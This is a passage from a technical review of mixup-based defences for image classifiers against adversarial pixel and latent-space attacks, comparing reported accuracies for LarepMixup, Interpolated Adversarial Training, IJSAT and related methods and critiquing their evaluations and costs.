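| CutMix | 82.14 | 65.51 | 69.67 | 64.41 | 36.79 | 39.74 | 57.59 | 43.50 |
| Puzzle Mix | 83.11 | 65.73 | 70.35 | 64.03 | 38.86 | 41.83 | 57.80 | 43.68 |
| Manifold Mixup | 71.10 | 49.26 | 52.49 | 44.08 | 25.33 | 27.19 | 50.16 | 38.64 |
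| PatchUp | 72.02 | 51.35 | 55.91 | 44.61 | 28.81 | 30.94 | 52.22 | 41.33 |
| LarepMixup, average | 84.02 | 68.86 | 72.65 | 66.98 | 39.03 | 42.03 | 60.02 | 46.72 |
| LarepMixup, mask | 84.60 | 66.56 | 71.22 | 63.69 | 39.27 | 42.54 | 58.36 | 44.80 |

And on SVHN, for the same network:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW | OM-FGSM | OM-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
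| Ordinary | 95.97 | 57.29 | 34.57 | 29.21 | 22.51 | 21.54 | 41.04 | 6.78 |
| Input mixup | 94.39 | 68.77 | 58.81 | 51.25 | 60.50 | 64.42 | 44.58 | 18.48 |
| CutMix | 94.19 | 68.78 | 59.52 | 52.50 | 57.45 | 63.62 | 44.31 | 17.87 |
| Puzzle Mix | 94.54 | 67.55 | 58.79 | 51.65 | 55.87 | 63.42 | 43.63 | 16.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 89.15 | 67.21 | 60.32 | 53.60 | 52.95 | 60.57 | 43.32 | 22.19 |
| PatchUp | 89.87 | 66.44 | 58.96 | 52.36 | 54.68 | 61.54 | 43.40 | 21.51 |
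| LarepMixup, average | 94.38 | 70.62 | 63.35 | 56.66 | 58.14 | 64.45 | 45.24 | 19.59 |
| LarepMixup, mask | 94.42 | 70.22 | 60.02 | 53.34 | 57.98 | 64.36 | 45.26 | 19.90 |

On CIFAR-10, one of the two LarepMixup modes had the highest accuracy under every attack. On SVHN, LarepMixup had the highest accuracy under five of the seven attacks. Input mixup was the most accurate under DeepFool, and Manifold Mixup was the most accurate under OM-PGD.

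The OM-PGD results for the two larger networks, with standard deviations over the six runs, make LarepMixup's advantage look smaller:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | SVHN, ResNet-34 | SVHN, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17.05 | 19.13 | 5.01 | 6.73 |
| Input mixup | 47.18 ± 2.29 | 49.81 ± 1.23 | 17.07 ± 0.85 | 17.17 ± 0.58 |
| CutMix | 46.40 ± 0.99 | 48.61 ± 1.24 | 16.25 ± 0.88 | 15.37 ± 0.75 |
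| Puzzle Mix | 46.31 ± 2.05 | 48.46 ± 1.39 | 15.89 ± 2.15 | 15.63 ± 0.98 |
| Manifold Mixup | 39.47 ± 1.34 | 40.93 ± 2.34 | 21.68 ± 1.26 | 22.97 ± 1.79 |
| PatchUp | 39.38 ± 1.63 | 42.30 ± 2.87 | 22.19 ± 2.72 | 21.95 ± 1.75 |
| LarepMixup, average | 47.99 ± 1.16 | 50.04 ± 0.52 | 16.88 ± 0.38 | 17.57 ± 1.23 |
| LarepMixup, mask | 47.30 ± 1.06 | 49.82 ± 1.10 | 17.01 ± 0.47 | 19.34 ± 3.09 |

By these figures, the older mixup methods also help against latent attacks. They roughly doubled or tripled the accuracy of ordinary training, although on SVHN every method still misclassified more than three quarters of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, LarepMixup with averaging beat input mixup by 2.6 points on the smallest network, which is more than run-to-run variation would easily explain, but its leads of 0.8 and 0.2 points on the larger networks are within that variation. Input mixup overlays images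 and uses no generator, so its near-tie with LarepMixup casts doubt on the claim that realistic mixtures are what protects a classifier on the manifold.

On SVHN, Manifold Mixup and PatchUp, the two methods Huang criticises for mixing entangled features, beat both LarepMixup modes on all three networks. This is some evidence against the entanglement argument, though one dataset can't settle it.

### Clean accuracy of the baselines

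The clean accuracies suggest that the comparison was unfair to the older methods. An early version of *Manifold Mixup* reports test errors for a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that correspond to 94.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 96.5% with input mixup and 97.1% with Manifold Mixup. Huang's figures for a network of the same type are 87.4%, 84.5% and 71.1%. Mixing raised accuracy in the original experiments but lowered it in Huang's, most of all with Manifold Mixup.

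A short training schedule is a likely cause. Huang limited every mixup method to 40 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten every ten epochs, so the last ten epochs ran at a thousandth of the initial rate.

A network that misclassifies 29% of clean images is unlikely to do well on attacked ones. A rough correction is to divide accuracy under OM-PGD by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the smallest network, this gives 57% for PatchUp, 56% for LarepMixup with averaging, 54% for Manifold Mixup, 52% for input mixup and 25% for ordinary training. The correction removes most of the gap between LarepMixup and the two hidden-feature methods.

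### Averages and masks on larger photographs

Huang compared the mixing modes on ImageNet-Mixed10, which Lin and colleagues had also used. It contains 256 by 256 photographs in ten broad categories. The network was PreActResNet-18, and each LarepMixup result is the mean of three runs. Both attack budgets were 0.02, which for pixels is about 2.6/255.

| Attack | Ordinary | Two codes, average | Two codes, mask | Three codes, average | Three codes, mask |
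| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.47 | 90.57 | 90.89 | 90.67 | 90.24 |
| FGSM | 13.93 | 17.09 | 16.21 | 16.71 | 17.29 |
| PGD | 2.00 | 5.38 | 4.68 | 4.73 | 5.81 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| DeepFool | 8.87 | 85.38 | 83.98 | 84.89 | 83.93 |
| CW | 0.10 | 84.61 | 83.16 | 84.19 | 83.28 |
| OM-FGSM | 26.90 | 59.91 | 28.61 | 57.36 | 28.21 |
| OM-PGD | 20.43 | 58.76 | 27.99 | 56.59 | 27.47 |

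Averaging raised accuracy under OM-PGD by 36 to 38 points, while masking raised it by only about 7. Huang's summary gives a single mean gain of 22.27 points over all four modes, which is not close to the gain from either method. Using three codes instead of two made little difference.

The conference slides attribute the advantage of averaging to same-class pairs, whose averages are more likely to stay on the class's manifold. Distance could matter too, because a latent attack with a small budget searches close to a code. About a fifth of two-code averages lie near one of the originals, within a tenth of the distance to the other. For masks, the share is only about 2%, again assuming the codes differ equally in every coordinate.

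Both explanations predict that averaging should have the same advantage on small images, but it barely does. Averaging beat masking under OM-PGD by 1.9, 0.7 and 0.2 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and masking was slightly ahead on all three SVHN networks. Perhaps swapping single coordinates does more damage to a large, detailed photograph than to a 32 by 32 image. It is safest to conclude only that averaging did much better than masking in one experiment with one network.

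AutoAttack reduced every mode's accuracy on these photographs to less than 4%. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network had kept up to 67% accuracy at more than twice the pixel budget.

### Fog, snow, warping and JPEG compression

Huang also tried four attacks that distort an image instead of adding bounded noise, each with 200 gradient steps. They resemble the unseen attacks on which Lin and colleagues tested DMAT. Here are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when seven networks from AlexNet to DenseNet-169 went from ordinary training to LarepMixup:

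| Dataset | Fog | Snow | Elastic warping | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | +28.17 | +5.19 | +31.79 | +29.53 |
| SVHN | +17.89 | +14.42 | +35.87 | +47.10 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.11 points on average. The gains are large, but they are measured only against ordinary training. Input mixup came close to LarepMixup under most other attacks on CIFAR-10, so without its scores here we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from mixing latent codes.

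Huang counts all four as off-manifold attacks because they alter the image directly. That label is doubtful for fog and snow, since a photograph of a foggy street is still realistic.

### Signs that the attacks missed the defended networks

The high accuracies under pixel attacks contradict earlier work. At a budget of 8/255, Pang and colleagues' mixup model kept 3.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. In Huang's table, input mixup keeps 68.12% under 100-step PGD at about 6.4/255. The slightly smaller budget can't account for a difference of more than 60 points. Neither *Manifold Mixup* nor Zhang and colleagues claim protection beyond single-step attacks. Verma and colleagues did not expect their method to resist attacks that can move in any direction, because it trains only on the directions between examples.

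Part of the problem is the PGD step size, which Huang lists as 0.10 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05. Each pixel can vary only within an interval 0.10 wide, so one step takes it to an end of the interval or beyond, and the projection puts it back at the end. The attack moves only between corners of the box of allowed changes and never refines its position. This could explain why PGD left even the ordinary network with 28.93% accuracy, while AutoAttack, which adapts its step size, left it with 7.59%. The slides give a step size of 0.02 for two other experiments, so the setting may have varied.

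On CIFAR-10, PGD did more damage than FGSM to all three ordinary networks, as expected, but less to all seven mixup variants of each network, 21 cases in total. A poor step size doesn't explain this reversal. Without a random start, PGD's oversized first step lands exactly on the FGSM image, so PGD couldn't do less damage than FGSM if it kept the most damaging image it found. On the two larger networks, even AutoAttack did less damage than FGSM to five of the seven mixup variants.

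The most likely explanation is that Huang computed the attacks on the ordinary network and then tested the mixup networks on the same images. An attack transferred this way is much weaker than one computed on the network being tested, and many-step attacks can lose more strength in the transfer than FGSM does. The ImageNet tests in the original mixup paper show both effects. The mixup model did better under the transferred ten-step attack than under transferred FGSM, and far worse under both attacks when they were computed from its own gradients.

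The CW scores on ImageNet-Mixed10 are even harder to explain any other way. AutoAttack fooled the LarepMixup networks on 96% of photographs with changes of at most 2.6/255, so nearly every photograph had an adversarial image very close to it. CW has no budget, and it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.10%, yet the LarepMixup networks kept about 84% under CW. Huang ran CW with a confidence setting of zero, which allows the search to return an image that is only just misclassified. DeepFool is also designed to go only just past the boundary. An image that barely crosses one network's boundary will often fall on the correct side of another's, even when the two networks are very similar. Attacks that use their whole budget go well past the boundary and would mostly still work on another network, as they do in that table.

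This is an inference from the pattern of scores. Huang specifies a white-box attacker with full access to the model's weights, but doesn't say whether each attack was recomputed for each trained network. In the chapter's opening summary, Huang claims robustness in both white-box and black-box settings, but labels none of the tables as black-box.

If the inference is right, the tables measure how much a network's mistakes differ from those of the ordinary network. Almost any further training changes those mistakes somewhat. A useful control would be to fine-tune the ordinary network for 40 more epochs without mixing and test it on the same attacked images, but the tables don't include this control.

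Huang reports no adaptive attack. Such an attack is less necessary for LarepMixup than for VarMI or Mixup Inference, because LarepMixup changes nothing at test time and leaves an ordinary classifier whose gradients an attacker can compute. PGD with small steps and several random starts, recomputed on each LarepMixup network, would already be a serious test.

### The comparison with adversarial training

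Huang reports that LarepMixup beat adversarial training under most attacks on CIFAR-10, including PGD according to the slides, and kept higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, adversarial training on PGD images was stronger against pixel attacks, but the dissertation reports that LarepMixup was stronger against latent ones. Both sources show this comparison in charts, without a table of figures.

It would be remarkable if LarepMixup outperformed PGD-based training under PGD, since that training prepares a network for the same attack. The result would also be unusual compared with other results. LarepMixup's 66.98% accuracy under AutoAttack is well above the 53.44% average of the RobustBench models that Bunzel reviewed, though those models faced perturbations of 8/255.

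Huang wanted each method to add the same number of examples, so the adversarial training in this experiment differed from the standard kind. PGD training used 50,000 attacked images, one for each training image, and an equal number of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues' method attacks every batch again with the network's current weights, so it would use two million attacked images over 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. DMAT used 25,000 pixel attacks and 25,000 latent attacks, whereas Lin and colleagues' version applies both to every image.

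Neither the dissertation nor the slides mentions regenerating these images during training. If the set was fixed, the network could learn to classify those particular images while new attacks on its updated weights still worked. The inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' objective is meant to prevent this. Using equal numbers of images is a reasonable way to compare two kinds of data augmentation, but the result doesn't show whether LarepMixup beats adversarial training as normally used.

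One finding does agree with Lin and colleagues. According to the slides, the ranking of PGD training and DMAT reversed between PGD and OM-PGD.

### One generator for attacker and defender

Huang's latent attacks start by inverting test images into the latent space that StyleGAN learned from the training set. The attacked images are therefore altered reconstructions of the test images, produced by the same generator as LarepMixup's training images.

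LarepMixup has two advantages over the other mixup methods because the attacks use the same generator as its training. Its training images contain the generator's characteristic blur and colour errors, and its mixtures vary images along the same coordinates that the attacker uses. Even with these advantages, LarepMixup leads only narrowly on CIFAR-10 and loses to Manifold Mixup on SVHN, which makes its results less impressive. Testing it against attacks from a separately trained generator would show how much of the protection carries over.

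The accuracy on unattacked reconstructions is also missing. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the original photographs right but only 60% of their reconstructions. If a latent attack then lowers its accuracy to 20%, the attack accounts for 40 points of the total drop and the generator for the other 30. Fine-tuning on generated images could recover those 30 points without making the classifier any more robust. Huang judged by eye that the CIFAR-10 reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, but inversion is harder for large photographs, where the reported gains under latent attack were largest.

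The mask results suggest that familiarity with generated images is not the full explanation. Masked mixtures also come from the generator, yet on ImageNet-Mixed10 they raised accuracy under OM-FGSM by less than two points. However, masking may have produced images too strange to resemble reconstructions, which could also explain the small gain.

### Invalid latent attacks on SVHN

The slides show SVHN digits attacked by OM-PGD with latent budgets from 0.02 to 0.3 and label some "Invalid OM-PGD". Huang explains that the images with the two largest budgets, 0.2 and 0.3, may have left the manifold of their original class. In other words, the attack may have turned them into different digits, as some attacks did when Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes.

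House-number images are prone to having their digit changed by a latent-space attack, because only a few strokes separate one digit from another. All ten digits share the same latent space, so only the perturbation budget prevents an attack from turning one into another.

Huang uses these invalid images to explain why LarepMixup helps less at large latent budgets. These are the average gains over ordinary training for seven networks, in percentage points:

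| Budget | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, OM-PGD | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, OM-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 14.54 | 10.18 | 12.51 | 10.27 |
| 0.05 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 24.67 | 17.93 |
| 0.1 | 32.32 | 11.64 | 29.27 | 12.21 |
| 0.2 | 14.57 | 3.60 | 18.13 | 4.53 |
| 0.3 | 6.78 | 2.26 | 12.38 | 3.05 |

The gains under PGD also shrink at large budgets, even though pixel noise seldom turns one digit into another. A strong enough attack defeats both defended and undefended networks, so the gains under latent attacks would probably shrink even if all of those attacks were valid.

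The main SVHN tests used a latent budget of 0.1, at which Huang says invalid examples are rare, judging by eye rather than by a count. Some of the errors that lowered the SVHN scores may therefore be correct classifications of digits that the attack had changed. Having people label a sample of the attacked images would give an estimate of how many, and could change the ranking if some networks classify altered digits correctly more often than others.

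No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The dissertation and the conference paper report the same work, so their agreement isn't a replication. Huang and colleagues released their code and the inverted datasets, so others could recompute the attacks on each trained network without first training a generator.

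## Mixup combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a classifier against pixel attacks but lowers its clean accuracy. Mixup tends to raise clean accuracy but gives little protection against these attacks, so several groups have tried combining the two.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, proposed a simple combination, usually shortened to IAT. Each training update has four steps:

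1. Mix pairs of clean images and compute the loss on the blends.
2. Attack the unmixed images with seven-step PGD.
3. Mix pairs of attacked images, along with their original labels, and compute the loss on those blends.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

The mixing can be input mixup or Manifold Mixup. Neither adds much computation, since the attack takes most of the time.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had a clean test error of 4.43% with ordinary training, 12.32% with adversarial training and 6.45% with IAT. The adversarial training in this comparison also used both clean and attacked images, so IAT's improvement comes from the mixing. These are the corresponding accuracies, with a pixel budget of 8/255 for every attack:

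| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Input mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Adversarial | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| IAT with input mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
| IAT with Manifold Mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |

IAT had almost six points higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and matched it under 20-step PGD. Its lead under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because input mixup alone did even better on that test but failed almost completely under PGD.

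Lamb and colleagues suggest two reasons for the recovery. Mixing enlarges the training set, which could help if adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. It may also stop the network from storing too much detail about individual images. To test the second idea, they froze each trained network's hidden features and trained a small network on those features to memorise random labels for 10,000 examples. The small network memorised 92.08% of the labels using features from ordinary training, 97.00% using those from adversarial training and 71.00% using those from IAT with Manifold Mixup. Adversarial training therefore seems to keep more image-specific detail, and mixing seems to remove much of it, but the experiment doesn't show that this detail caused the loss of clean accuracy.

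### How IAT fares under longer attacks

The tables in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* also show IAT losing ground to adversarial training as the attack takes more steps. With a smaller residual network and a budget of 5/255, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | 5 steps | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 57.65% | 56.32% | 56.17% |
| IAT with input mixup | 58.71% | 54.97% | 54.44% |
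| IAT with Manifold Mixup | 59.26% | 56.77% | 56.40% |

With input mixup, IAT goes from about one point ahead of adversarial training to 1.7 points behind. With Manifold Mixup, its lead shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.2.

The change is larger on SVHN. Under seven-step PGD, the wide network was slightly more accurate with IAT than with adversarial training, for either kind of mixing. Under 20 steps, its accuracy was 46.53% with adversarial training, 47.21% with IAT using Manifold Mixup, and only 41.60% with IAT using input mixup. The claim that IAT preserves robustness therefore holds for most of these experiments, but not all.

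Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. Attacks computed on a different model were always weaker than attacks computed on the IAT model, and a budget of 50/255 reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Like the unlimited-budget test of Manifold Mixup, these checks are evidence only against severe masking.

### Mixing before or after the attack

In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) used AutoAttack to test IAT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. IAT had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (86.45% vs. 84.15%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (41.27% vs. 44.71%). They concluded that mixup improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

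Their explanation is that IAT attacks the images too early. It finds the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ for one image and $\delta_j$ for another, then blends the two attacked images. The blend contains the perturbation

$$\lambda\delta_i + (1-\lambda)\delta_j,$$

which is generally not the worst perturbation for the blended image. It is also smaller. Suppose both attacks move every pixel by the full budget, in directions that are unrelated between the two images. In an even blend, the changes cancel at half the pixels, so the average change is only half the budget. When all mixing weights are equally likely, the average is three quarters of the budget.

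Robust Mixup, their repair, reverses the order. It blends two clean images first and then searches for the perturbation that most increases the mixed loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \lambda L\big(f(\tilde{x}+\delta), y_i\big) + (1-\lambda)L\big(f(\tilde{x}+\delta), y_j\big).$$

The mixing weight is still random, so the method finds the worst perturbation of a given blend but doesn't search for the worst blend. Bunk and colleagues had explored optimising the weight as well in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021), using PGD to search between training images for places where predictions change abruptly.

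*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* also compares the two orders and concludes that mixing first gives more robustness but lower clean accuracy. The evidence for the robustness gain is weak, since mixing first raised only three of the seven accuracies reported for CutMix, two of them by no more than 0.2 points.

### Joint attacks through a normalizing flow

Lau and colleagues also changed the attack used in training. Unlike DMAT, which keeps pixel and latent attacks separate, their joint attack puts both kinds of change into one image:

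$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\Big(f\big(G(G^{-1}(x)+\zeta)+\delta\big),\, y\Big).$$

Here $\zeta$ changes the latent code and $\delta$ changes the pixels. Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training (IJSAT) applies this attack to blended images and replaces $L$ with the mixed loss.

Computing the inverse $G^{-1}$ exactly requires an invertible generator, such as a normalizing flow. A flow is a chain of invertible functions, so it can compute the exact code of any image and reproduce the image exactly from that code. A GAN usually reproduces a photograph only approximately. For CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used a flow called Glow, which adds computation to training but not to classification.

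However, exact inversion weakens the link to the data manifold. A flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and even an image of pure static has a code. The generator's Jacobian is square and invertible, so it no longer removes the part of the pixel gradient that points away from realistic images. Only the small latent budget keeps the attack near the original image. With a flow, a latent attack is a pixel attack with a different measure of perturbation size, and the perturbed image may not stay realistic.

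An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the parts of the method:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, pixel budget 8/255 | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| Adversarial, pixel budget 16/255 | 68.91% | 52.78% | 47.32% |
| Joint attack with a GAN | 76.43% | 47.04% | 43.10% |
| Joint attack with a flow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% |
| Joint attack with a flow, then mixup | 83.08% | 53.12% | 47.59% |
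| Mixup, then joint attack (IJSAT) | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% |

The joint attack provides nearly all the added robustness. It can change an image more than a pixel attack limited to 8/255, so Lau and colleagues tested whether raising that limit would work as well. Doubling it gave about the same robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, compared with 1.4 for the joint attack. The flow also did much better than the GAN, which supports their argument for exact inversion.

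Robust Mixup itself contributed little, gaining 0.56 points under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack compared with mixing after the attack. Its clearer benefit came late in training, when it avoided the drop in PGD accuracy that ordinary mixup showed after the first cut in the learning rate.

### Seen and unseen attacks

Lau and colleagues compared IJSAT with other methods on CIFAR-10. They counted elastic warping, JPEG distortion and $L_2$ pixel attacks as unseen because no method trained on them:

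| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Elastic warping | JPEG | $L_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% | 45.16% | 26.71% | 18.75% |
| IAT | 86.45% | 47.88% | 41.27% | 59.09% | 31.15% | 22.97% |
| DMAT | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% | 56.72% | 38.42% | 28.60% |
| TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% | 54.73% | 32.55% | 22.72% |
| IJSAT | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% | 59.74% | 30.01% | 23.18% |

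IJSAT had the best average, only 0.12 points above TRADES, and was less accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack. Adding the joint attack to TRADES raised its accuracy from 48.87% to 49.10% under AutoAttack and from 54.73% to 58.66% under elastic warping. DMAT was the most accurate under JPEG and $L_2$ attacks but did poorly under AutoAttack. Lau and colleagues attribute both results to the GAN's inexact reconstructions.

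IAT beat plain adversarial training on all three unseen attacks, with a 14-point lead on elastic warping. Mixing may therefore help more against unfamiliar distortions than against the pixel attack used in training.

IJSAT did better on On-Manifold ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' set of rebuilt photographs. Their latent codes were already known, so Lau and colleagues did not need the flow for inversion:

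| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | OM-PGD, 50 steps | Fog | Snow | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAT | 76.75% | 37.58% | 9.41% | 27.07% | 48.36% | 13.33% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.19% | 14.31% |
| TRADES | 72.34% | 47.76% | 10.04% | 26.86% | 51.13% | 10.28% |
| IJSAT | 73.72% | 50.85% | 23.92% | 32.70% | 57.23% | 22.47% |

IJSAT was the most accurate under every attack, but changes in the training setup may account for part of its 13-point lead over DMAT under PGD. The DMAT figures are identical to those in Lin and colleagues' earlier paper, while the TRADES figures are new and higher. Under fog, for example, TRADES had 18.14% accuracy in the earlier paper and 26.86% in the IJSAT paper.

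Plain adversarial training had 7.23% accuracy under OM-PGD, and IAT raised this by only two percentage points. Adding pixel mixup to training on pixel-space attacks still leaves a classifier with almost no defence against latent-space attacks.

Lau and colleagues also report 96.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for IJSAT, one percentage point above input mixup. That result comes from a separate model trained without pixel perturbations, so it can't be combined with the robust accuracies above.

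### Do the two papers conflict?

Lamb and colleagues say that mixing preserves robustness, whereas Lau and colleagues say mixing reduces it. Much of this disagreement comes from the attacks used. In Lau and colleagues' tests, IAT trailed adversarial training by 2.0 points under 20-step PGD and by 3.4 points under AutoAttack. In Lamb and colleagues' results, IAT with input mixup also fell behind as the attacks became longer.

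The baselines differ too. Lau and colleagues define adversarial training as training on attacked images only, while IAT also trains on clean ones. Including clean images tends to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy even without mixing, so their comparison doesn't show that mixup caused the whole 3.4-point loss. Lamb and colleagues' baseline included clean images, which isolates the effect of mixing, but they did not test it with AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on that baseline and on IAT would largely settle how much of the loss comes from mixing.

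Lau and colleagues' ablation does isolate mixup, and mixup did not reduce robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% without mixup and 47.59% with it. But they mixed very lightly, listing a Beta parameter of 0.1, which makes about four fifths of blends at least 90% one image. Lamb and colleagues used a parameter of 1 for input mixup, which makes only a fifth of blends that uneven. The ablation therefore shows only that light mixing is harmless.

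The two sets of results are compatible if mixing mainly shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In Lau and colleagues' tests, IAT had 2.3 points higher clean accuracy than adversarial training but 3.4 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest of these attacks. TRADES did the opposite, losing 1.3 points of clean accuracy and gaining 4.2 under AutoAttack. Someone who wants higher clean accuracy may still prefer IAT.

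### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) blends each image $x$ with a more heavily attacked version of itself. PGD finds a perturbation $\delta$, and the method doubles it to get a point called the adversarial vertex, $x + 2\delta$. The model then trains on a random point between the image and the vertex.

The label becomes less certain toward the vertex. For CIFAR-10, the clean image keeps its full label, while the vertex gets a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. At the ordinary adversarial example, halfway between them, the true class has a probability of 0.55. Lee and colleagues intended these soft labels to stop the network from overfitting to the attacks used in training.

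The method reached 93.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.88% for adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, it raised accuracy from 46.34% to 58.23%. When the same attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, the gain was about half as large, from 47.35% to 53.63%. Label smoothing alone reached 50.60% against that attack. Lee and colleagues warned that their method might not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training.

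They also combined it with Feature Scatter, another form of adversarial training, and reported 82.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD. This figure probably greatly overstates the model's robustness. Changing the attack's loss to Carlini–Wagner lowered the accuracy to 71.88%, and changing one of the soft-label settings from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered the PGD accuracy to 71.55%. On CIFAR-100, the combined model was slightly more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. AutoAttack would be a much better test of these models.

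### Early stopping and weight averaging

Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training even though the training loss keeps improving. Both mixup and early stopping limit this decline. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tested mixup with $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that, even with the best $\alpha$, combining mixup with early stopping did no better than early stopping alone.

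Weight averaging changed this result. This method tests a running average of the weights from many training steps instead of the latest weights. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, mixup lowered the best robust accuracy of the unaveraged network but raised robust accuracy after averaging. A likely reason is that mixup keeps the network robust for longer, which leaves more good sets of weights to average. CutMix did clearly better than mixup. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, specifies that these results came from a WRN-28-10 network under 40-step PGD.

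### Mixing in robust training in 2025 and 2026

One of the strongest recent results on CIFAR-10 uses no mixup. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.76% clean accuracy. The best model in Bunzel's review of RobustBench has a similar robust accuracy of 75.28%. On CIFAR-100, Wu, Song and colleagues' model reached 44.07% under AutoAttack and 82.45% on clean images.

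Wu and colleagues combine TRADES, a large vision transformer, weight averaging, label smoothing and images from a diffusion model. Their "mix ratio" is the share of generated images in the training data, and the images themselves are not blended. For a smaller transformer, raising this share from zero to 90% increased accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.85% to 73.77%. Label smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by at most about half a point. Generated images can supply the variety that mixup was meant to provide, without soft labels based on a mixing weight. Wu and colleagues did not test whether mixup would improve this recipe.

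Recent AutoAttack results for mixup within adversarial training are hard to find, so the best direct evidence on IAT is still the 41.27% that Lau and colleagues reported in 2021. Much of the gap between that figure and 74.97% comes from larger networks, longer training and more data, so it doesn't measure how much mixing reduces robustness.

Older PGD scores can't substitute for AutoAttack results. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original tests in almost every case. The difference can be large even for adversarially trained models. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a model trained with a fast form of adversarial training had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

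Some research on new mixing methods still relies on much weaker tests. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six methods on ResNet-18 and uses FGSM as its adversarial test. Its own method misclassified 72.52% of the attacked images, compared with 88.24% for CutMix. It also had the highest clean accuracy, so it may well be a better augmentation, but FGSM can't establish that it is more robust.

Other work combines adversarial training with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one image rather than different images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which penalises a network for giving different predictions for the original image, its AugMix version and an attacked version. On X-ray images, the method kept clean accuracy high but lost some adversarial accuracy, much as IAT did under AutoAttack.

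## What the latent-space methods cost

Input mixup and Manifold Mixup add almost no computing time, because averaging pairs of images or hidden features takes far less time than the classifier's own calculations. Most of the repairs that use a generator lose much of this advantage.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) report training times on CIFAR-10 in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. With a WRN-28-10 network on one A100 GPU, 100 epochs took about 55 minutes with ordinary training and 10.7 hours with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Adding input mixup should barely change the ordinary training time. To be a much faster alternative to adversarial training, a mixing method has to take far less than 10.7 hours.

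### What each method adds

| Method | Trained in advance | Computed once per image | Extra work in each training step | Extra work at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input mixup | Nothing | Nothing | One average | None |
| Manifold Mixup | Nothing | Nothing | One average | None |
| AdaMixUp | Nothing | Nothing | Running and updating two extra networks | None |
| VarMixup | VAE | One encoder pass | One decoder pass | None without VarMI |
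| AdvMix | StyleGAN | Inversion | Up to 35 attack steps through StyleGAN | None |
| DMAT | StyleGAN | Inversion | Five pixel and five latent attack steps | None |
| LarepMixup | StyleGAN and an ordinary classifier | Inversion, 1,000 steps | One generated image | None |
| IJSAT | Normalizing flow | Nothing | Inverting each blend, then attacking it through the flow | None |

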